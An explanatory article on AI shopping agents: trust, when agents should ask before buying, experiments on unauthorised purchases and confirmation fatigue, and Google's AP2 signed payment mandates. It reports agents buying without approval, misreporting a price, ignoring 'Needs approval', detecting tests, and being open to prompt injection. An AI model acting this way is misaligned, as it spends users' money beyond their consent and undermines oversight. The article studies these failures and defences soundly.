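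The researchers thought this kind of trust could be fragile because it rests on assumptions, though it can survive if people mainly notice what confirms it. A single phone alert made Fowler worry that Operator might go on a bigger spending spree.

Trust within a household is stronger because it rests on better evidence. A wife who lets her husband do the shopping can judge him by years of his own purchases for the same household, while a new user of an agent has only other people's results. OpenAI's 607 test tasks are a large sample, but they give an average over tasks that someone else chose. An agent's skills can also be uneven in ways that a person's rarely are. After Operator missed the minus sign in the internet offer, it found in the small print that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period, which many people would have missed.

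A partner who has lived with Fowler would also probably know whether he was asking about egg prices because he wanted eggs or as an experiment for his column, and would surely know what he thought of paying $31. Operator had little more to go on than a sentence and an address. An agent can learn more about its user over time, but a malicious web page might trick it into revealing what it remembers. OpenAI turned off ChatGPT agent's memory of past conversations at launch for this reason.

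Unlike a partner who shares the shopper's budget, Operator lost nothing when it bought the eggs. OpenAI could lose customers over a national newspaper story about a $31 carton, but that is a much weaker incentive than sharing the bill. The company's interests can also differ from the shopper's. Merchants paid OpenAI a small fee on each sale made through Instant Checkout. OpenAI said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed, but offering Instant Checkout was one factor in how merchants selling the same product were ranked. Wagman notes that OpenAI takes no cut of wallet purchases at launch and warns that this could change.

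A spouse who buys the wrong thing can apologise, take it back and remember the argument next time. Wanting to avoid that argument also makes them careful before they buy. An agent can produce an apology too, but it loses nothing by apologising, so people look for someone else to hold responsible. OpenAI accepted that Operator had failed. In other cases, people may complain to the shop. Matt Maher, a technology consultant on the panel that Kahn covered, said that if his agent bought him an unwanted blazer from the Gap, he would probably still complain to the Gap and expect a refund.

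A husband's weakness for gadgets affects one household, but many copies of the same model are likely to share the same weaknesses, so a checkout page that hides fees from one agent may well hide them from thousands. If agents made a million purchases in a day and skipped the confirmation in 2% of them, 20,000 purchases would go through without approval, even if most of the buyers turned out to be content. However, OpenAI can correct a fault for everyone at once. It gives its models their confirmation policy as written instructions partly so that it can change them quickly when a problem appears.

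The agent itself can also change, sometimes without its user doing anything. In 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on the newer o3. The new version asked for confirmation slightly more often, in 92.1% of cases compared with 90.8%. But newer versions were not always more cautious. In one set of tests, the o3 version refused 98% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, while its successor, ChatGPT agent, refused 89%. In coding work, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to go beyond what the user intended, though it rarely did so.

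An agent also doesn't necessarily learn a user's limits by working for them longer. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in which the scope of their permission often changed without anyone saying so. Dots went moderately beyond their permission in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI found no severe violations, and the increase may only reflect the greater number of chances to make a mistake. Still, these results show no sign that dots became better at judging the limits as they went along.

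### What an agent can offer that a spouse can't

A company can test an agent more thoroughly than anyone could test a family member. Before anyone gives the agent a card, the company can put it through 607 trial decisions, publish how often it asked first, and repeat the test after each update. The results are useful even to a first-time user. Fowler could have learned from them that Operator didn't always ask when it should have.

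Agents may also be better than people at accepting a change of mind. In one test, OpenAI changed a dot's situation mid-task, for instance by withdrawing its permission. The dot responded correctly in all 17 cases where the permission had explicitly changed. In *Debenham v Mellon*, a hotel manager's wife ordered dresses on her husband's credit after he had forbidden it. Anyone who hands over a card to another person has to allow for such disobedience.

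Software can also keep a full record of its actions, which few people could do. Fowler could reconstruct some of what Operator had done. But he learned of the purchase from his card company's record, and Operator's own report had the wrong price. It is safer to track an agent's spending with a record that the agent doesn't write.

Finally, a user can set strict limits on an agent's spending without causing offense. Many people would be insulted if their partner gave them a card that worked at one supermarket, for up to $20, until Friday, but a user can give an agent such a card and cancel it without explanation. If the payment system enforces the cap, it holds even when the model makes a mistake. A $20 cap at Instacart would have blocked Fowler's order, however Operator had interpreted his request.

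Good test results don't prove that an agent will behave well in someone's home. OpenAI cautions that a model that never fails in testing may fail elsewhere, and that models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. The company also designs most of the tests itself. A spouse's record is much smaller, but it comes from the same household that the next purchase will affect.

### How people loosen the controls

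In the 2026 survey mentioned earlier, by the consulting firm Accenture, most people said they would delegate shopping tasks, but few would let an agent buy on its own. A product like ChatGPT Wallet fits those preferences because the agent does most of the work and the person approves the payment. But the survey records what people expect to do, and most respondents had probably never let an agent pay for anything. They could become less cautious as they use agents, or more cautious after a bad purchase.

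The best evidence of what people do over time comes from programming. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes and runs software on the user's computer. It originally asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn that off. Anthropic studied how often people did so as they gained experience, looking at those who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Its findings appear in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's report, and in a summary on jc-aiwiki.

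People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Anthropic took the gradual increase as a sign that trust was building.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. This can be consistent with trusting it more. Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, but once they stop doing so, they have to step in when they see something going wrong.

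Trust may not explain all of the change. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have been more relaxed from the beginning. Others may have grown tired of being asked for permission. By June 2026, 62% of users had either run Claude Code in a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a common type of command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Users approved 97% of the requests they saw, and Anthropic suspected that many were clicking by reflex.

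In August 2026, Anthropic stopped requiring users to approve each of Claude Code's actions by default on most of its plans. A separate automated check now reviews the actions, lets safe ones go ahead and blocks those that look risky. If it blocks three in a row, the user has to start approving actions again. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. In Anthropic's tests, the automated check caught more dangerous commands than people did, so the new default may well be safer. But a beginner's agent now starts with freedom that earlier users had to choose to give it. When beginners first use the agent, they are trusting partly in the automated check, which they know no better than the agent itself.

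It isn't clear how far this carries over to shopping. Programmers may use an agent many times a day, and they can often undo its mistakes by restoring an earlier version of their files. A shopper who let an agent buy something once a week would need more than 14 years to reach 750 purchases. At that rate, someone who started using Operator on the day it came out would have made about 25 purchases before OpenAI launched its successor, and OpenAI changed the model during that time.

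## Experiments on when an agent should ask before buying

People who let an agent shop for them have to decide which purchases it should ask about first. Each question takes some of their attention, but skipping one risks a purchase they would have refused. They can work out which matters more in a given case with simple arithmetic, using rough values from recent experiments for some of the quantities.

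### What a question is worth

Let *p* be the chance that the purchase is wrong, and *L* the loss that the person can't recover if it is. Let *d* be the chance that the person notices the error when the agent asks, and *c* the cost of the interruption. A question saves *d* × *p* × *L* on average, so asking pays when

*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an agent has found a pair of shoes for $120. There is a 5% chance that they are wrong, an interruption costs the shopper 50 cents, and she always notices a mistake when asked. If the shoes are final sale, a mistake costs her the full $120. Asking saves her 0.05 × $120 = $6 on average, so the agent should ask. If she can return them for $8 postage, a mistake costs her only $8, and asking saves 40 cents on average. That is less than the interruption costs, so the agent should buy without asking.

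Now suppose she has been approving things all day, answers by reflex and notices only 5% of mistakes. Asking about the final-sale shoes now saves an expected 0.05 × 0.05 × $120 = 30 cents, so it is no longer worthwhile. Buying them without asking is still unsafe, because the expected loss is $6. She needs a better check, or the agent should not buy the shoes.

These numbers are illustrative, and other reasonable ones give different answers. In Visa's shopping benchmark, models bought something before finding out everything the customer needed in about 23% of runs. If all those purchases were wrong, a question about the returnable shoes would save $1.84 instead of 40 cents. The 50 cents is also debatable. It is the value of a minute and a half at $20 an hour. Tapping "approve" takes far less time than that, though the interruption can be more of a burden than the tap.

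The formula also treats a question only as a chance to prevent a mistake, although the answer may help the agent choose something better. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version. The agent estimates how well its best choice would suit the user now, and how well its best choice would suit them after each possible answer. It asks only if the average improvement is greater than a set penalty for asking. The researchers tested this on flight choices and on shopping requests with details removed, so that a request for a red Adidas T-shirt in medium became a request for a T-shirt. Across these tasks and two guessing games, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the penalty is the same for every question, and the method makes no allowance for a user who is getting tired.

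The timing of an agent's questions also matters. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it has about a 60% chance of getting through ten steps without an error. A person who checks only at the end may have to search back through all ten and wait while the agent redoes the later ones. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places checks to minimise the user's total time. They had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. With checks along the way, people finished 13.54% faster than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred them. An agent filling a large grocery order may therefore do better to ask a question partway through, for instance when it has to replace an out-of-stock item.

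### Where people draw the line

In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu and colleagues use the term "auto-purchase line" for the boundary between what an agent may buy alone and what it must ask about first. They wanted to know where people draw this line, whether AI models respect it, and whether software can learn it.

The researchers began with real hotel reviews from Booking.com and real reviews by Amazon customers who had raised the same concern, such as fit, about at least two products. From these they wrote short cases, each describing a shopper, a request and one candidate product. In the most favourable version, the product suited the shopper's taste, the product information answered her main concern, the price was normal, the item was in stock, and she could return it for about $8 in postage.

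The researchers then kept the product and request the same and changed one factor at a time. They removed the evidence about the shopper's concern or made it contradictory, made the item final sale, raised or lowered the price, or added a low-stock warning. A few cases deliberately combined changes, such as a suspiciously large discount from a seller with no ratings. There were 18 versions for each of ten clothing shoppers and five hotel guests, for a total of 270 cases.

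Fifteen people judged the 270 cases. They treated the shopper's profile as their own and chose the most freedom they would give the agent: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. One person judged every case and the others judged 60 each, for a total of 1,110 judgments.

Even in the most favourable version, only 26 of 63 judgments were for letting the agent buy automatically, while 33 were for having it confirm first and 4 were for not letting it buy. This fits the Accenture survey, in which few people would let an agent complete a purchase alone.

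By the arithmetic above, these people look too cautious, since they stood to lose only $8 in the clothing cases. They may have thought the chance of a mistake was higher than 5%, or wanted to make the decision themselves. But people who chose "confirm first" on a card also didn't have to answer a question later, as they would with a real agent, possibly at an inconvenient time. Their judgments therefore probably overstate how often people would want to hear from an agent they used every day.

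The judges also often disagreed, and were unanimous in only a fifth of cases. Their agreement score was about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed most about final-sale items, where nearly everyone wanted the agent to confirm before buying. They agreed least about price and about products that didn't suit the shopper's taste. For those products, 24% of judgments were not to buy, 47% were to confirm and 29% were to buy automatically. People also gave the agent more freedom with hotels than with clothing, choosing automatic purchase in half of the hotel judgments and a quarter of the clothing ones. This may be partly because a shopper has less to lose on a booking with free cancellation than on a parcel that costs $8 to send back.

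### What the models did

Shimizu and colleagues gave the same cases to sixteen models and measured how often each bought when the person judging the case had not authorised an automatic purchase. The rates ranged from 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 87% for Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B. Newer models were not consistently better. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, bought in 61% of these cases. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra.

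These rates depended heavily on the instructions, which told the model that the user had delegated the purchase, did not want to hear from it unless truly necessary, and would regard a mere recommendation as an unfinished task. A separate comparison varied the user's wording from cautious to permissive. When users told the models to check with them if in any doubt, the models stopped buying on weak evidence, but they also bought in only about a third of the most favourable cases. The rates of 39% to 87% therefore describe models working under instructions that favour completing the purchase. A company might well give a shopping agent similar instructions, since customers want one that gets things done.

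The models were also cautious about the wrong things. They almost never bought an item priced above the shopper's stated limit, but below it they mostly ignored the price, whether it was 12% or 90% of the maximum. This is somewhat defensible because the shopper could return these items, and the postage was the same for cheap and expensive shoes. Whether an item is final sale matters far more, since a final sale raises the possible loss from $8 to the whole price. Yet under the most permissive wording, the models held back from buying in only 17% of cases with final-sale clothing and 10% with non-refundable hotel rooms.

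The models were not much better at accounting for the chance of a mistake. Each model also had to report whether the product information settled the shopper's concern. In 60% of the purchases on weak evidence, the model had reported that the evidence was missing or conflicting but bought anyway. Reading product pages better would not have prevented those purchases. The models also bought 89% of the items described as a poor match for the shopper's taste.

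### A separate check and a personal line

Since the models often recognised that evidence was weak but bought anyway, Shimizu and colleagues added a second, cheaper model. Before each purchase, it read the shopper's concern and the product information and judged whether the information addressed the concern. If the information didn't, the agent had to ask the shopper. Under the most permissive wording, the agents had bought on weak evidence 36% of the time, and the check reduced this to zero. It led to 181 questions, compared with 657 if the agents had confirmed every purchase. When the evidence was good, the check led to a needless question in only 2% of cases.

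The check worked partly because the second model had no purchase to complete. When the researchers relied instead on the shopping agent's own report about the evidence, they caught only 60% of the bad purchases. But the test was easy, because the researchers had written product information that either clearly answered the concern or clearly didn't. Real product pages are vaguer, and the seller writes them. The check also didn't cover final-sale terms or price.

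The judges disagreed too much for any single rule to suit them all, so the researchers also tried personal rules. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's judgments and turned it into a short policy card, with lines such as "confirm first when non-returnable". Adding the card to the instructions improved all sixteen AI models. The rate of unauthorised purchases fell by 35 percentage points on average, to between 11% and 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 42% to 11%, but Qwen3-Next-80B still bought in 48% of the cases where it should not have.

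With the cards, the models asked for confirmation in 32% of cases, up from 4%, and failed to make 36% of the purchases that the person would have allowed, up from 15%. The researchers also tested each card on the same cases they had used to write it. The result therefore shows that models can at least partly follow a good description of what someone would allow, but not that the description would hold for later purchases.

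In another test, the researchers fitted the statistical model to some of a person's judgments and used it to predict the rest. With 30 to 40 judgments, it predicted that person's auto-purchase line correctly in a median of 79% of cases (range 61% to 93%). Predictions from other people's judgments were much less accurate, so the disagreement between judges was not just noise.

The 0.79 is less impressive than it looks because most people withheld permission most of the time. In a related comparison, always guessing each person's most common answer was right in 68% of cases, while the learned line was right in 82%. The gain is useful, but an agent that misjudged one purchase in five would still need another safeguard for expensive ones. A line learned from one kind of purchase also did not work for the other. For the one person who had judged every case, a model trained on clothing or hotels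 was right in 83% to 91% of cases of the same kind but only about 32% of cases of the other kind, no better than guessing among three answers.

It is uncertain how well the findings apply to real shoppers. The fifteen judges came from the researchers' own professional and academic circles, and they played shoppers whose profiles they had read, with no money at risk. Two of the judges also co-wrote the paper, although leaving them out did not change the main results. Nobody judged the same case twice, so it isn't known how consistent each person's judgments would be over time. The cases were synthetic and far tidier than those in a real shop.

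### What people do when the agent asks

Shimizu and colleagues counted an agent as successful if it stopped to ask, but they didn't study how the person would have replied. Yan's experiment examined people's replies and found that they were not very protective.

Participants supervised an agent through a scripted day that included a trip. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were part of the job, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond it, including two purchases nobody had requested: $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass. Yan compared three ways of giving permission. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, an AI model let some actions through and passed the others to the participant. The third group wrote the standing rules described earlier and chose "ask" for most of them.

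| | Approved every action | AI model chose what to ask | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Questions per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent supervising | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approved the $12 insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approved the $25 lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Unrequested actions blocked, of all seven kinds | 60% | 54% | 40% |

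People who wrote their own rules had the least protection. They had significantly less than the group that approved everything, but their difference from the AI-review group was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules didn't reliably save time either, because the rules took time to set up.

Tiredness doesn't seem to explain the result, because the group with the most questions refused most often. The result also can't come mainly from cautious people blocking purchases in advance and leaving only easygoing people to answer. For spending, 31 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask". Even if the other four had all refused the insurance, 54% of the group would still have accepted it, compared with 35% of the group asked to approve everything. People who had just written rules may have assumed that anything reaching them had already passed some kind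 of test, but participants in Yan's experiment weren't asked for their reasons.

Some participants may also have wanted the insurance. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, but a traveller can reasonably accept a useful suggestion. Still, many people approved actions they had earlier rejected. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they felt about examples of each kind of action. In 56 cases, someone who had said "never" to an example was later asked about the matching action, and they approved it 24 times. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, including those whose rules had blocked the least.

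The experiment lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money, which probably made people more relaxed about a $25 lounge pass. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the random assignment, to even out the group sizes. Without them, the group had only 16 people, but the pattern was the same.

The information on an approval screen also affects what people approve. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests in office tasks, including procurement. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. Volunteers approved 55% of these when an ordinary prompt briefly described the next action. They approved 24% when a fuller screen showed the user's restriction and the exact action, and explained what the action's effect would be, given what the agent had already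 done.

They also took longer, at 33 seconds per decision instead of 16, and refused slightly more of the legitimate requests. The extra 17 seconds would be worth it for the final-sale shoes. If a refusal rate of 76% instead of 45% carried over to shopping, each question would save another $1.85. A good prompt for the shoes would presumably mention that the sale is final and that the page doesn't describe the width. The approval screen in ChatGPT Wallet shows the items, total and card, which may not reveal either problem.

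### Confirmation fatigue

People who have to approve too many actions start paying less attention to them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls this approval fatigue, and the more general term is confirmation fatigue. In the arithmetic of asking, *d* falls as the number of questions rises, so each question also makes the next one less effective.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how sending a reviewer too many actions could make an agent less safe. The simulation used 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them deliberately hard to judge, which Turan labelled as safe, needing approval or dangerous enough to block. An AI model scored the risk of each action, and those above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every problem until the number of reviews exceeded its capacity. After that, its chance of catching a problem fell by two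 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. For example, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have a 60% chance of catching a problem at the 45th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

With that capacity, 57% of risky actions got through when the agent sent every action to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64%. When Turan doubled the reviewer's capacity to 50, the best share to send rose to 72%, and sending everything still let more risky actions through. Risky actions get through when the agent asks too rarely, or so often that the exhausted reviewer misses them.

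Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumptions. If a reviewer gets worse with every question, there will always be some point beyond which questions do harm. The simulation doesn't show where that point lies for a real person, and it used programming commands instead of purchases. Its main use is to show what follows if people do tire. If the shopper with the final-sale shoes is past her limit, each unnecessary question lowers her chance of catching a later mistake by two percentage points, which costs 0.02 × $6 = 12 cents for every similar purchase still to come that day.

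*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that real reviewers behave this way, though over months instead of minutes. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, in 11,429 reviews. They approved 28% of the agents' submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, while their written comments per review fell by 22%. Over the same period, approval of code written by people in the same projects fell, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

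Reviewers may have had good reason to approve more of the agents' work if the agents had improved. Yu and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality. They think habit better explains much of the change, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But someone who trusts an agent for good reasons may also comment less on its work. Interviews and a survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that the causes are hard to separate even for one person, because how closely software practitioners watched an agent depended on the risk, their trust in it, how much time they had and how tired they were.

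A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence of fatigue. Users of Claude Code approved 97% of requests, but if 97% of the requests were fine, a perfectly attentive user would also have approved 97%. To measure *d*, researchers must know which requests were bad, as Yan and Hossain and colleagues did. The next table applies their results to the $120 shoes, keeping the chance of a mistake at 5%.

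| Who answers the question | Share of bad requests refused (*d*) | Saved per question, final sale | Saved per question, $8 return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who always notices | 100% | $6.00 | $0.40 |
| Hossain and colleagues, fuller screen | 76% | $4.55 | $0.30 |
| Yan, approving every action (two purchases) | 66% | $3.97 | $0.26 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 45% | $2.70 | $0.18 |
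| Yan, own rules (two purchases) | 39% | $2.32 | $0.15 |
| Turan, exhausted reviewer (assumed) | 20% | $1.20 | $0.08 |
| The tired approver above (assumed) | 5% | $0.30 | $0.02 |

If an interruption costs 50 cents, asking about the final-sale shoes is worthwhile in every row except the last, while asking about the returnable ones never is. The final-sale question stops being worthwhile only if attention falls below about 8%, and all the measured groups were well above that. However, those groups were in short studies where many of the requests were bad. A shopper who sees one bad purchase in twenty, week after week, has much less reason to stay alert.

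The case against asking about returnable shoes is weaker than the table suggests. Participants in Yan's first group spent about eight seconds on each question, which is worth only 4 cents at $20 an hour. If that time were the only drawback, asking would be worthwhile in nearly every row, even for the returnable shoes. Whether an agent should ask about small purchases therefore depends mostly on how much the interruption reduces people's concentration and their attention to later questions, which none of these studies measured for shopping.

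### How today's agents ask

All of this assumes that the agent asks when its user has told it to. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner (*How Agents Ask for Permission*, 2026) tested that assumption on five commercial products: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. They set up new accounts, gave each product access to a test email account or a folder where the product allowed it, and tried the same tasks under every available setting.

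Most of the products relied on asking users for permission often. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. When the products didn't ask, they tended to leave the decision to an AI reviewer that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its own browser. It opened Gmail without asking, although chat mode needed permission to do so.

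The Claude chatbot let users set each kind of action to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". Under "Needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking. A browser log listed the action as not requiring approval, and when the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. Inferring permission for an unsent draft is not unreasonable and does little harm, but a user who picks "Needs approval" for purchases would expect to be asked every time, because the setting's name doesn't suggest that the model might decide otherwise.

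Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 permission systems that researchers and developers had proposed. Many aimed to reduce the user's work, for instance by accepting rules in plain English or predicting what the user would allow. Others focused on making rules precise, or on enforcing them with ordinary software that gives the same answer every time. None fully combined low effort, precise rules and consistent enforcement. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. The commercial products generally did this better. Lacking this ability would be a serious gap in a shopping agent, since people's budgets and their opinions of the agent change.

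Their product tests cover software that changes quickly, and Anthropic has since changed how most of its apps handle approval. The researchers could observe only the products' outward behavior, and they tested email and files instead of payments. OpenAI's own tests, in which its models asked before nearly every financial transaction, suggest that at least one company treats purchases more strictly than drafts.

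### Where the findings seem to conflict

Shimizu and colleagues found that personal rules made agents much safer, while Yan found that they made people less safe. Much of this disagreement comes from what each study counted. Shimizu and colleagues counted purchases that an agent made without asking. By that measure, the people who wrote rules in Yan's study did very well, because only 15 of 245 unrequested actions (6%) went ahead without approval. Yan counted every action that went ahead, including the 133 that people approved. A policy card that makes an agent ask before buying could still let most of the same purchases through if its owner approved them.

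The rules also differed. Yan's participants had to choose one rule for all spending before they knew what the agent would try to buy. "Never" would have blocked the airport ride they needed, and "allow" would have let the agent buy the lounge pass, so "ask" was a sensible choice. The policy cards came from judgments about particular products and could treat a final-sale item differently from a returnable one. People probably find it easier to say what they would do about a particular pair of shoes than to write a rule about spending. Yan similarly suggests that an agent could notice what its user keeps approving and propose a narrower rule for them to accept.

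Yan's experiment was too short to test Turan's claim, though its results also seem to conflict with Turan's simulation. The people who answered the most questions in Yan's study were the best protected, but they answered only 18, and a simulated reviewer with a capacity of 25 would still be perfectly fresh at that point. The experiment does cast doubt on Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which Turan acknowledges is optimistic. Real people approved 40% of the unrequested actions without having had much chance to get tired, so even fresh reviewers miss many such actions or don't mind them.

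Researchers still disagree about whether an AI model should decide when to ask. Michael and Roesner are wary of AI reviewers because users can't inspect them and attackers may be able to fool them. But the reviewers in the other two studies chose their questions well. The separate check that Shimizu and colleagues built caught every purchase based on weak evidence. The model in Yan's second group referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants and spared them eight questions about legitimate ones. In that group, the participants' answers were less reliable than the model's choice of what to ask. However, both reviewers worked from honest descriptions, and neither study included a seller trying to deceive them.

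Yan proposes that for purchases the shopper can undo, the agent should show a short countdown instead of asking, and buy unless the shopper cancels. That would suit the returnable shoes, where a missed mistake costs $8. It would work poorly for the final-sale pair, because the agent would buy them even if the shopper wasn't looking at her phone.

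## Permission limits in payment systems: Google's signed mandates

A spending limit can protect a shopper who isn't looking at her phone, as long as the payment system, not just the agent, enforces it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for building such limits into payments. Google announced it in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, PayPal and Etsy, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The central element of AP2 is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy.

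Google's mandates have changed names. *The Next AI Frontier*, an October 2025 guide from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes an Intent Mandate, which recorded the person's instructions, and a Cart Mandate, which confirmed a specific purchase. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent buys and a Payment Mandate for how it pays. Each can be open, setting limits on a purchase the agent has yet to choose, or closed, authorising one particular purchase.

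Google released version 0.2 of AP2 in April 2026 and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure logins. AP2 has little record in everyday use so far. As of 28 July, Lumar, a company that assesses how ready websites are for agents, knew of early pilots but no verified production use by an outside company.

### What a digital signature proves

Anyone who signs digitally has a pair of linked keys, which are very large numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. To sign a record, software computes the record's hash, a short value that changes if even one character of the record changes, and combines it with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the record, but only someone with the private key can produce a matching signature.

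If a shop signs a basket containing a $45 camera and somebody then changes the price to $54, the basket's hash changes and the signature check fails. AP2 also uses hashes to tie records together. The closed Checkout Mandate and the closed Payment Mandate both contain the hash of the basket that the shop signed, so nobody can attach an approval for the camera to a different basket.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the record and that it hasn't changed since. The contents may still be false, since a shop can sign a description of a "waterproof" camera that leaks. The records may also be incomplete. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) points out that a signature identifies who made a report but not what they left out.

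### Who signs and who checks

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and assembles the basket. The merchant sells the goods, and its payment processor handles the payment. A credential provider, typically a digital wallet, holds the person's payment details. The fifth role is the "trusted surface", the screen where the person approves a mandate. One company can fill several of these roles.

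Google's designers assumed that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treated every AI model in the system as a potential attacker. The approval screen and the code that checks mandates must therefore be ordinary software with no AI model in them. Operator's confirmation step worked only if the model triggered it, whereas under AP2 a model that skips the approval step has no valid mandate to show the shop.

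| Record | Contents | Signer if the person is present | Signer if the person is absent | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final basket | Items, price, terms | Shop | Shop | Shop, against the mandate |
| Open Checkout Mandate | Acceptable products and shops | Not needed | Person | Shop |
| Open Payment Mandate | Limits on amount, payee, date and card | Not needed | Person | Wallet, payment processor and, where involved, card network |
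| Closed Checkout Mandate | Approval of one basket | Person | Agent | Shop |
| Closed Payment Mandate | One amount, payee and card | Person | Agent | Wallet, payment processor and, where involved, card network |

The shop and the payment processor also sign receipts recording whether they accepted the purchase.

"Person" in the table covers two kinds of signer. The person may have a digital credential, for example in a wallet app, that signs when they approve. Alternatively, the company that provides the agent can sign with its own key after showing the person the approval screen. That is simpler, but shops and wallets then have to trust that the company obtained the person's consent. The company must also keep the key where the agent can't use it.

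### Buying with the person present or absent

If the person is present, the agent fills a basket, the shop signs it, and the agent picks a card from the wallet. The approval screen shows the person the basket and the payment. When they approve, for instance with a fingerprint, the software creates the two closed mandates. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token. The agent then gives the shop the token and the Checkout Mandate. The shop checks that the basket is the one it signed, and the processor checks that the payment belongs to that basket before taking the money.

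This would feel much like ChatGPT Wallet to the shopper. AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary checkout page could often do the same job, because the shopper sees the final basket either way.

In the person-absent version, the agent buys without the person there to approve the final purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of telling an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent first repeats back what it expects to buy. The person approves a set of limits, which become the open mandates, and can then leave. These mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent that obtained a copy couldn't use them.

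When the agent finds a suitable basket, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them along with the open ones. The shop and the wallet check the purchase against the limits. If the shop can't tell whether the basket meets them, it can return an error that brings the person back to approve the purchase directly.

### A camera for at most $50

Suppose a shopper wants an agent to buy a camera for at most $50, from shop A or shop B, within seven days. She approves the open mandates on Monday 7 December.

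| What she wants | How AP2 expresses it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| At most $50 | A maximum amount of 5000 cents | Wallet |
| Shop A or shop B | A list of allowed shops in each mandate | Shop and wallet |
| Within seven days | A last payment date of 14 December | Wallet |
| One camera | A list of acceptable product numbers, quantity one | Shop |

The hardest part to express is "a camera", because AP2's item limit works by product number. The agent has to search first and propose particular models, perhaps four, for her to approve. She could leave out the item limit, but then the agent could buy $50 worth of batteries. The seven-day limit applies to when the agent pays, so a camera it buys on the last day could arrive a week later.

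With four approved models on the list, the checks would work out as follows.

| What the agent tries to buy | Result |
|---|---|
| A listed camera for $45 from shop A on Wednesday | Accepted |
| A listed camera for $46 plus $9 delivery | The wallet refuses, because the total is $55 |
| A listed camera for $45 from shop C | The wallet refuses, and shop C should too |
| A listed camera for $42 and a case for $6 | The shop refuses, because the case is not on the list |
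| A listed camera for $45 on Tuesday 15 December | The wallet refuses, because the date has passed |
| A second listed camera for $40 on Thursday | The agent's software should prevent it; the wallet may refuse |
| A listed camera for $49, final sale, from shop A, though shop B sells it for $35 with free returns | Accepted |

Some of these refusals are more dependable than others. Shop C could skip its required check, but the wallet checks the payee separately. In the $6 case, only the shop is required to compare the items with the list before payment. If it didn't, the signed records would reveal the mistake in a dispute, but only after she had paid.

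AP2 is even less certain to prevent the purchase of a second camera. It forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless the agent has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. But wallets, card networks and processors are not required to reject overlapping purchases, though they may. AP2 suggests having ordinary code control the agent's signing key, so that the AI model can't approve a second purchase by itself.

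The $49 camera is an authorised purchase but the wrong one. It could even be unsuitable for what she needs, if she wanted it for a snorkelling holiday and none of the four models is waterproof. Every signature would still be valid, and the purchase would still be within every limit. AP2's documentation presents the limits as a cap on the harm when an agent chooses badly, and doesn't promise that they prevent bad choices. Risking $49 is much better than giving the agent a card with a $5,000 limit.

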